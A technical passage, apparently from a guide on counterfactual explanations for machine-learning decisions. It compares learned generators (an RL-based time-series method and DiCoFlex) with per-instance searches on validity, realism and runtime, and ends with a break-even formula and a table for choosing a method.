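A solver still has to run separately for each person. A learned generator is a second model that the engineer trains once, after which it turns each refused application directly into an approved one.

*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (November 2026) trains its generator by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise had proposed this approach for counterfactuals in 2021. The version for time series needs only the classifier's predictions and works as follows:

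1. Train an autoencoder on the data.
2. Take a training example, compress it and choose a target class.
3. Let a network called the *actor* propose a changed version of the compressed series, and add a little random noise so that it tries new things.
4. Decode the proposal into a full series and query the classifier. The reward is 1 if the classifier assigns the target class and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward from the proposal.
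6. Adjust the actor to raise the critic's prediction while keeping the decoded series close to the original, using a mixture of L1 and squared L2 distance.

Steps 2 to 4 run 50,000 times, with regular updates to both networks. Query-only access is enough because the engineer can differentiate the critic, a smooth approximation of the classifier's yes-or-no answers, which have no useful slope themselves. After training, a new explanation takes one pass through the actor and the decoder, without the critic.

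The experiments covered 13 datasets, with series from 24 to 2,709 values long. On average, 95% of the generated counterfactuals reached the target class, with rates between 80% and 100% on most datasets. The experiments compared the generator with three specialised methods and a Wachter baseline that changed the raw values of the series directly. The Wachter baseline was among the three closest methods in both L1 and L2 distance, and its largest change at any single moment was smaller than the generator's. So the simple search did well at minimising distance, even with thousands of features.

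The Wachter baseline's counterfactuals looked less like real data than the generator's. One detector of unusual inputs, where lower scores mean more typical data, scored the generator's series below 0.1 on every dataset, while the baseline's scores extended towards 0.4. A second detector showed little difference between them. In plots of hand movements, the Wachter counterfactuals had abrupt local distortions, while the generator's curves kept more of the original rise and fall. The generator avoided such distortions by spreading its changes over the whole series, which made its L1 and L2 distances larger.

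The runtime results compare datasets by the number of series to explain, not by the length of the series, and larger datasets don't necessarily have longer series. The longest series, with 2,709 values, come from a dataset with 370 test examples, while the dataset with the most test examples, 2,850, has series of 301 values. On sets of 28 to 150 examples, the one-by-one searches finished sooner because training took up most of the generator's time. On sets of 1,320 to 2,850 examples, the generator had the lowest total time of all the methods. Those totals seem to exclude the time needed to train the autoencoder, even though the researchers compared four sizes of autoencoder for each dataset.

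DiCoFlex, Furman and colleagues' generator for tables, learns from examples instead of rewards. For each person in the training data, it finds the most similar people to whom the model gives the desired decision. It then trains a *normalising flow*, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to produce profiles like theirs. DiCoFlex queries the model only to label the training data. Because the samples are random, one applicant can get many different suggestions.

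On a modern graphics card, DiCoFlex took 0.12 seconds in total to generate one counterfactual for each of 100 people. DiCE, REVISE and a similar latent-space method called TABCF each took more than 1,000 seconds on average, or over 10 seconds per person. These times are for methods descended from the 2017 method, and the 0.12 seconds excludes training.

DiCoFlex also achieved lower continuous distance than the Wachter baseline on all five datasets, averaging 0.46 against 4.49 on the 23-feature credit-card data, for example. This is surprising because the Wachter method is designed to minimise distance, but the measure excludes categorical features. In the census data, DiCoFlex changed about half of the eight categorical features, while the Wachter baseline changed none. An applicant might find one large change in income easier than changing occupation and three other categories. DiCoFlex's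 perfect validity score also calls for some caution, because the researchers generated up to 100 candidates per person and selected ten by validity alone.

DiCoFlex also cannot guarantee that a feature stays fixed. When asked not to change age, it still moved age by more than 5% of its range in 7% of the census counterfactuals, compared with 83% without the request. An ordinary search can hold age exactly fixed, but with a generator like DiCoFlex, the engineer has to reject the counterfactuals that change age and sample again.

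### When training pays for itself

A generator is worth training if it saves more time than the training takes. If training takes T seconds, a search takes s seconds and the trained generator takes g seconds per explanation, the number of explanations n has to satisfy

n > T / (s − g)

A generator as fast as DiCoFlex takes about a thousandth of a second per explanation, so g hardly matters. If training takes one hour and each search takes 13 seconds, the average for handwritten digits on a 2019 laptop, the generator makes up its training time after 277 explanations. That number depends heavily on the speed of the search being replaced.

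| What the generator replaces | Seconds per explanation | Explanations needed to repay one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient search on credit data | 0.02 | 180,000 |
| Exact solver on a small network | 0.31 | 11,613 |
| Gradient search with 30 tumour measurements | 2.68 | 1,344 |
| Gradient search on digits | 13 | 277 |
| Numerical gradients on digits | about 2,800 | 2 |

The times come from different computers, so only large differences mean much. At 13 seconds per applicant, a lender with ten thousand refused applicants would need to search for about 36 hours, and a generator would clearly be worthwhile. At 0.02 seconds per applicant, the same job would take a little over three minutes.

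The generator has to be retrained whenever the model changes, because it learned to change the old model's decisions, so its training time has to be made up again. A lender that replaces its model every month and refuses 200 people a month would need 43 minutes of searches per model, less than the hour it takes to train the generator.

For an auditor who pays per prediction, training a generator can cost less than a single search. Training for 50,000 steps, with one prediction for the original input and one for the changed version at each step, takes 100,000 predictions. At a tenth of a penny each, that is £100, while one search with numerical gradients on 30 features can cost up to £600. DiCoFlex would need only one prediction per training record, or about 30,000 on datasets like those in its tests. Both methods also need a good sample of data, which the auditor may not have. If she wants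 only a few explanations, random sampling is likely to be cheaper still.

An engineer can use different methods for different applicants. If a generator fails for 5% of ten thousand applicants, running the 13-second search for each of those 500 takes less than two hours. A short search can also start from the generator's successful outputs and bring them closer to the original. Every result still needs the usual checks.

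### Choosing a method

Access to the model is the first thing to consider because it rules out the most options. An exact solver needs the model's full internals, a gradient search needs its gradients, and the sampling methods and both generators can work from predictions alone. After that, the type of feature matters more than the number of features, at least on datasets with up to 60 columns. For exact solvers, the table below gives the model sizes that Ignatiev and colleagues tested, but larger models may also be manageable. "Few" means too few explanations to justify training a generator.

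| Access to the model | Features | Explanations | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internals, linear score | Any table, with or without categories | Any number | Linear or mixed-integer programme |
| Full internals, small trees or a network with tens of units | Up to about 60 columns | Up to several thousand | Exact solver, with an extra step to reduce the size of the change |
| Gradients, larger network | Table of mostly numerical columns | Few, or many if each search is fast | The 2017 search with soft-thresholding, restarts and removal of unneeded changes |
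| Gradients, larger network | Table with many categories | Few | Random sampling, or the 2017 search repeated for the likeliest categories |
| Gradients | Images or long series, for a person seeking an explanation | Few | Prototype or latent-space search |
| Gradients | Images or long series, for an auditor seeking weaknesses | Few | The 2017 search, even if the results look unrealistic |
| Predictions only | Table | Few | Random sampling, then removal of unneeded changes |
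| Predictions only | Images or long series | Few | Prototype search without the prediction loss |
| Gradients or predictions only | Any, with plenty of representative data | Thousands from a model that rarely changes | Learned generator, with a search for the cases it gets wrong |
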